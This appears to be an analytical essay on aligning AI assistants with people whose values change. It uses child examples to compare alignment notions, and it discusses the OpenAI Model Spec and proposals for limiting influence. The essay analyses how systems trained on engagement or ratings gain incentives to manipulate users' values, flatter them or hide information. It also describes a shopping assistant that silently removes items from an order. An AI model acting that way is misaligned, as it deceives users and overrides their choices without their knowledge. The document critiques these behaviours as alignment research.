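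If one plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the system should follow it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous. The piano case is ambiguous because the child ranks stopping highest and the adult who continued ranks continuing highest.

They compare eight notions of alignment for such cases. To apply them here, suppose childhood lasts one period, adulthood lasts $n$ periods, and the earlier ratings apply to each period. The system chooses once, at the start, and if it does nothing, the child stops.

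| Notion of alignment | Whose values judge each period | Choice in the piano case |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through it | Depends on $n$ |
| Final reward | The last self | Conditioning |
| Initial reward | The child at the start | Stop |
| Natural shifts reward | The self who would have existed without the system | Stop |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self living through it, but the system may not alter how values develop | Stop |
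| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | Stop |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen as the authority | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must rate the plan at least as highly as inaction | Stop |

Real-time reward sounds fair, because the child judges childhood and the adult judges adulthood. With $n$ adult periods, stopping is worth $3 + 4n$, continuing $6n$, and conditioning $-10 + 10n$. If there is one adult period, stopping is best, with 7 against 6 for continuing and 0 for conditioning. If there are two, continuing is best, with 12 against 11 for stopping and 10 for conditioning. If there are three or more, conditioning is best. The ranking changes even though nobody's values do, because a longer adulthood adds more contented years to weigh against the child's distress.

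Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. By their definition, a notion of alignment creates an incentive to influence someone if every best plan under it makes the person's values develop differently than they would without the system. Their theorem covers cases where a person can move from one set of values to another but not back. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

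In their main example, Bob initially rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates further exposure at 100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30 and exposing him every time earns $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait, which they enjoy briefly before coming to distrust everything it recommends. A system that planned further ahead would account for this distrust and avoid the clickbait. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

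Relying on the person's initial values doesn't remove the incentive either, because it can lead a system to lock those values in. If the child at the piano wanted to start again at nine, a system still using the ratings from age seven would have a reason to discourage it. Serving the initial values can also push the person away from them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he has become miserable and wants to stop.

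The other notions look safer because they choose stopping in the piano case, but for three of them this depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the parents have already arranged lessons that will continue unless somebody cancels them. Inaction now means continuing, so natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all choose continuing, even though the child's values and the adults' ratings haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice.

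ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, looks for plans that every self considers better than inaction, then rules out any plan that could be improved for one self without making it worse for another. It resembles Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge, a gentle push towards one option, is acceptable if the person endorses it both before and after. ParetoUD protects adults well against manipulation, but it is far too strict for young children, because a toddler who doesn't want a vaccination could veto it.

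Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues also match these notions to existing systems. Training recommenders by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots on human ratings, as is usual, resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. The chatbot therefore has an incentive to flatter people or hide information, as the shopping assistants trained on immediate ratings did.

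The paper's examples are small and invented, so they prove that each notion can go wrong but don't show how often this happens in real systems. But the disagreement remains even though the paper assumes that the system knows everyone's values and exactly how they will change, so better preference learning alone won't resolve it.

Another example shows why the ratings can't distinguish lessons from conditioning. Diana, tired and scrolling on her sofa, rates an AI trainer's nudge to exercise at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates further nudges at 100. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, and hardly anyone would want the system to convert Bob, yet any rule based only on that structure must treat them alike. A designer who wants to permit piano lessons and forbid conditioning has to give the system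 more information, such as whether the child could still have come to hate the piano.

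## Rules for weighing the three kinds of evidence

A system may be able to observe what a child is choosing now, estimate fairly well what the child would want on reflection, and roughly predict what the child will think as an adult. When the three disagree, the system needs a rule for deciding what to do.

The simplest rule is to act on the values that best explain the child's choices so far. The system could instead estimate what the child falsely believes and how steeply the child discounts future rewards, correct for both, and act on the values it infers after that correction. It could use hindsight ratings, like the shopping assistant whose simulated customers rated it after learning how their purchases turned out. It could aim for the approval of the child's later self, with a limit on how far it may change that self. Or it could keep the child's options open, and ask the child or a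 carer before doing anything that is hard to undo.

| Rule | Sweets | Piano | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit observed choices | Hand over the two | Stop | Kool-Aid today, and Kool-Aid at thirty |
| Correct for bias | Four, if the child ranked four higher beforehand | Stop, unless the child has a false belief or hasn't thought about later years | Kool-Aid today; ignore the forecast |
| Use hindsight ratings | Four, if children who waited say it was worth it | No verdict for years | Kool-Aid today; later, whatever the adult enjoys |
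| Later approval, with limited influence | Four | Continue, if approval is likely and ordinary teaching is within the limit | Kool-Aid today, and no training to like coffee |
| Keep options open and ask | Ask at breakfast, then put the two out of sight if the child agrees | Ask why, then perhaps try a short extension with a review | Kool-Aid today; ask again as the child grows |

Under all five rules, the child gets Kool-Aid this afternoon, because no version of the child is worse off for it. The rules give different answers about what the adult will want, but no one has to choose the adult's drink for another 26 years.

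In the sweets case, whether the rules agree depends mostly on facts that someone could check. If the child said at breakfast that four sweets were worth the wait, and trusts the adult to bring them, every rule except fitting the choices leads to four. If the child prefers two however far off both options are, correcting for bias doesn't change that preference. Hindsight ratings may still favour four, because the child gives them after the wait is over.

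The rules conflict more deeply in the piano case. The child can give an adult's judgment of the decision only years later. A system could ask other adults who wanted to stop at seven, but those who continued probably differed from those who stopped in family and talent as well as lessons. The decision also helps shape the adult who will judge it, unlike a choice between two sweets and four.

Keeping options open is a way of acting under uncertainty, so a system can combine it with any of the other rules. But it has drawbacks. Keeping piano as an option uses up the child's afternoons, and asking a carer gives the decision to someone with their own interests.

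The choice of rule would also affect an ordinary video app. Suppose a preschooler plans to watch two cartoons, but the app starts a third as soon as the second ends, and the child watches it. A system that infers preferences from choices records a liking for three cartoons and may play three tomorrow. But the child didn't have to ask for the third. If the app stopped after two and the child then asked for another, the request would be much better evidence of what the child wants.

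### One more term of piano

A rough calculation shows when a short extension is worthwhile. Suppose one more term of practice would reduce a reluctant child's enjoyment by 3 units. Suppose also that one in five such children would come to love playing if they kept going, and that for them the remaining lessons and the years of playing afterwards would be worth 20 units. For the other four, the remaining lessons would reduce enjoyment by another 10. After the extra term, the parents, the teacher and the child review how it went, and the child continues only if they conclude that the child will come to love playing.

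If the review is always right, the extra term is worth $-3 + 0.2 \times 20 = 1$. Committing to all ten years now is worth $-3 + 0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 10 = -7$. The table compares both options with stopping, under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Stop now | One more term, then review | Ten years regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review is always right | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| The review is right three times in four | 0 | −2 | −7 |
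| The review is always right, but half of the children who would love playing come back to it after stopping | 2 | 1 | −7 |

The extra term is worth having only for what we learn from it. With these numbers, the review has to be right more than eleven times in twelve. Few predictions about a seven-year-old are that accurate, so another term of the same scales would be hard to justify. A term with a new teacher or the child's favourite songs would be a better test, and the child would probably dislike it less.

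The easier an option is to undo, the stronger the case for it. In the last row, stopping is the better choice because many of the children who would have loved the piano return to it anyway. A late start matters more for a child who might become a concert pianist, and much more for a child who wants to stop learning to read. Reading also has a far larger benefit, which almost every child gets, so no plausible amount of boredom would justify stopping, and a trial term would be pointless.

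Age affects how much the child's own forecast should move the odds. Suppose that 80 per cent of children who will never love the piano say "I'll never like this", and so do 60 per cent of the seven-year-olds who would come to love it. Hearing this from a seven-year-old lowers the chance that the child will love it from 20 to about 16 per cent, and the extra term is still just worth it if the review is reliable. If only 20 per cent of the fourteen-year-olds who would come to love it say this, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, and the extra term is worth −1.8. The parents should therefore keep the seven-year-old going for a term and let the fourteen-year-old stop.

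The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child also ties the weight of a child's views to age and maturity, without setting ages or percentages. But it treats being heard as a right, which the calculation leaves out because it uses the child's view only as evidence. Parents therefore have a duty to listen to the child even when nothing the child could say would change the odds.

The system's uncertainty is a reason to wait or ask only if doing so will reduce it. Otherwise a cautious system could keep recommending one more term indefinitely. At three terms a year, if parents agree to one more term nine times, those terms add up to three years of practice and a loss of 27 for the child, even though the parents never decided on three years.

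### When children refuse a request

Children face the same conflict when they help each other. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson (2016) showed 100 five-year-olds recorded videos of a child asking for chocolate. The participants believed they were sending snacks to this child in another room or another school. In one condition, the child's mother then said that chocolate always made the child sick, and the child agreed. Each participant chose which of two snacks to send.

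| Request and alternative | Chocolate makes the child sick | Sent chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for chocolate; fruit snacks also available | No | 15 of 20 |
| Asked for chocolate; fruit snacks also available | Yes | 5 of 20 |
| Asked for chocolate; carrots also available | No | 17 of 20 |
| Asked for chocolate; carrots also available | Yes | 15 of 20 |
| Asked for carrots; chocolate also available | No | 5 of 20 |

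Most participants overrode a harmful request when they could send something nearly as nice, but not when the alternative was carrots. Someone who weighs pleasure against harm would do the same. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to the other child, fruit snacks 8 and carrots 2, and getting sick from the chocolate subtracts 5. Chocolate is then worth 5 overall, less than the fruit snacks but more than the carrots. The last row makes it unlikely that the participants were simply sending what they liked best themselves.

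The five-year-olds had to send one of the two snacks, so the results don't show that they would refuse outright. It is also unclear how deliberately they weighed the options. Of the 15 who sent fruit snacks instead of the harmful chocolate, only four mentioned sickness when asked why. Martin and colleagues also point out that some may have wanted to avoid blame.

Overriding a request is less serious when it serves the other person's own goal. In an earlier experiment by Martin and Olson, an adult who wanted to pour water asked three-year-olds for a cup they knew was cracked, and they gave her a working one instead. That resembles correcting a false belief. The child who asked for chocolate knew what it would do and had never said that the goal was to avoid sickness, so sending fruit snacks was more clearly paternalistic, meaning that it overrode the child's wishes for the child's own good.

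Before deciding whose judgement wins, an assistant should look for an attractive alternative, as in the snack example. For the piano pupil, short lessons with favourite songs may be that alternative, as the fruit snacks were. Telling the pupil to practise scales for another ten years seems much like offering carrots.

Children also judge adults who refuse. In *Early Evaluations of Caregivers Who Help and Hinder Safe and Dangerous Goals*, Tompkins and Powell (2025) told 80 American four- and five-year-olds stories about mothers whose babies wanted to play with a basket of toys or a basket of sharp tools. Each mother carried her baby either to the basket or away from it. The children rated each mother from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good), so 2.5 is neutral.

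| What the mother did | Age 4, at a museum | Age 4, online | Age 5, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the baby reach toys | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.54 |
| Kept the baby from toys | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Helped the baby reach sharp tools | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Kept the baby from sharp tools | 3.09 | 3.46 | 4.42 |

Even the four-year-olds condemned the mother who gave her baby what it wanted when that was dangerous. They were much less sure about the mother who protected her baby, and at the museum their average rating of her was not reliably above neutral. The five-year-olds clearly approved of her. The stories showed the baby crying after the mother carried it away, which may have influenced the younger children.

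Opinions were also less clear when the baby wanted balloons. Children who thought balloons were unsafe had no consistent view of the mother who kept the balloons from her baby, although the seven five-year-olds in this group tended to approve. Tompkins and Powell suggest that the children may have doubted their own knowledge of what is safe.

These judgements suggest that children accept protection most readily when the danger is obvious. But they are judgements of other people's mothers, so they don't show that a five-year-old would welcome being carried away from the scissors. *Children's Normative Evaluations of Pro- and Anti-Autonomy Decisions*, a master's thesis, similarly found that children and adults both consider people's welfare when judging whether to override their choices. A parent who insists on piano can't appeal to this kind of agreement, because stopping lessons poses no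 obvious danger.

### What developers ask of their assistants

Companies that build AI assistants have begun to publish their own answers. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

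*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages that bear most directly on reflection. In them, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond if given relevant information, a reminder of overlooked consequences or time to think. For instance, it can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

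This approach combines correcting for bias with asking. A prediction about what the user would want on reflection gives the model a reason to speak, and the user's answer determines what the model does. In the sweets case, the assistant would remind the six-year-old about breakfast but would not hide the sweets without permission.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, because a short pause does almost no harm and the user can settle the question. The case is harder if the user still wants to send the email after reading the reminder and the model still has good reason to expect the user to regret it. As Mowshowitz reads the Spec, the model should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it. OpenAI's models may not always follow this policy, since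 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits they "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

In an explanation of its approach published in March 2026, OpenAI argued that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This is one reason for restraint that has little to do with how well a model can predict regret. A parent who is wrong about the piano affects one family, while a company that builds the same mistake into an assistant repeats it with every user.

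According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT model spec with new safety principles for teens*, OpenAI's principles for users under 18 prioritize safety, encourage support from people offline, and call for age-appropriate treatment and transparency. On riskier topics, the model should offer safer alternatives, much as the five-year-olds did when they offered fruit snacks. These principles deal mainly with danger and would give little guidance to an assistant whose user was safe but bored with scales.

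Anthropic, a rival developer, has written a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Relying on character leaves more of the weighing to the model. That could help in cases the rules don't cover, but it would make the assistant's behavior harder for a parent to predict.

### Putting limits on influence

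Two proposals from 2026 would make longer-term interests a more explicit target. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that a system that people use for long enough will inevitably affect what they want. They let the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five limits:

- It should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
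- The person at the end of the period should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- It should not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

Their name for the second limit is reflective endorsement, but it corresponds to future endorsement, because the judge is the later self. On its own it would permit the conditioning that produces a delighted adult. The third limit is supposed to prevent this. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under some baseline policy $\pi_0$:

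$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $d$ measures how far apart two sets of preferences are, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any one time, and $B$ is the budget for the whole period.

Suppose a piano app leaves a child liking music two points more, on a ten-point scale, than a human teacher would have. If the gap lasts, it uses two points of the budget every year, or 20 over ten years. Over a long enough life, a fixed budget rules out any lasting change, even a welcome one. The formula can also miss large effects. If the app is equally likely to make a child like music four points more or four points less than the teacher would, the expected liking is the same as with the teacher, and the formula gives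 an influence of zero. A better version would compare the whole range of possible outcomes.

The baseline matters at least as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. Ordinary piano lessons count as almost no influence by that standard, though they may count as a lot when compared with no lessons. Carroll and colleagues had the same trouble defining inaction. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baselines and tolerances are moral choices, and they see a central purpose of their framework as making those choices explicit. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tutor that a child uses every day would need stronger guarantees than a metronome.

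Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the more practical proposal that companies offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval of the next answer. Developers would judge this mode by later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, which they could measure by contacting willing users after days or weeks. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

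Training such a mode is harder than measuring its results, because one late outcome has to guide the training of many earlier answers. Anderson and colleagues describe three methods, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging someone to see another person's perspective. The second trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results. A follow-up after two weeks would probably detect regret about an angry email, but if a child had given up the piano, it would mostly detect relief.

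### The objection from paternalism

Critics can object that both proposals let a system impose its idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues invite this objection by comparing a good assistant to a parent who refuses a child's requests for candy. They also compare it to a therapist and a mentor, which are better models for adults. Unlike a parent, who can withhold the candy, a therapist can only disagree with a client, who is free to leave.

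Anderson and colleagues answer the objection by saying that users should choose the mode, see brief reasons when the assistant disagrees, and be able to overrule it. This answers most of the objection for adults who deliberately turn the mode on. It works less well for a seven-year-old, because a parent would probably choose the mode and the child would experience it as another adult giving orders. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. For example, the American pupils offered a commitment to better behaviour accepted it more often when it was the default.

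The limits in *Constructive Alignment* protect people from a system that changes what they want, but protect them much less from one that overrules them. Suppose a shopping assistant predicts with high confidence that a man will be better off without cigarettes, and leaves them out of his order without telling him. It hasn't changed his preferences or given him false beliefs about smoking. If he wouldn't mind much afterwards, it may satisfy all five limits. Kanwal and Tran also say that intervention may be necessary where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. That is plausible in clear cases, but someone still has to decide which preferences qualify. To protect adults, a designer would need to add a rule about whose decision it is.

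For adults, a warning often achieves most of what a refusal would. Suppose 1,000 people are about to send angry emails, and 700 of them would regret it. Blocking every email prevents 700 regrets but also stops 300 people who had good reason to send theirs. A reminder might persuade 500 of the 700 to wait, while the 300 still send their emails. If each regretted email counts as a loss of 1 and each wrongly blocked email as a loss of $k$, blocking is worth $700 - 300k$ and the reminder is worth 500, so the reminder is better whenever $k$ is above two-thirds. For example, if wrongly restricting someone is twice as bad as letting them make a mistake, the reminder is worth 500 and blocking is worth 100.

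Young children are less likely to benefit from a reminder about regret, because most six-year-olds can't reliably predict it. That strengthens the case for a parent to put the sweets away, but it doesn't give an assistant the same right over an adult who has read and understood the warning, even if the assistant is fairly sure they will regret their choice.

Adults sometimes want more than a warning. If a woman chooses the coach at breakfast but can switch instantly to the concierge when she is tempted at eleven, she may defeat her own purpose. She could decide in advance that any switch takes effect only the next morning. The assistant could then hold her to her earlier decision without judging what is good for her.
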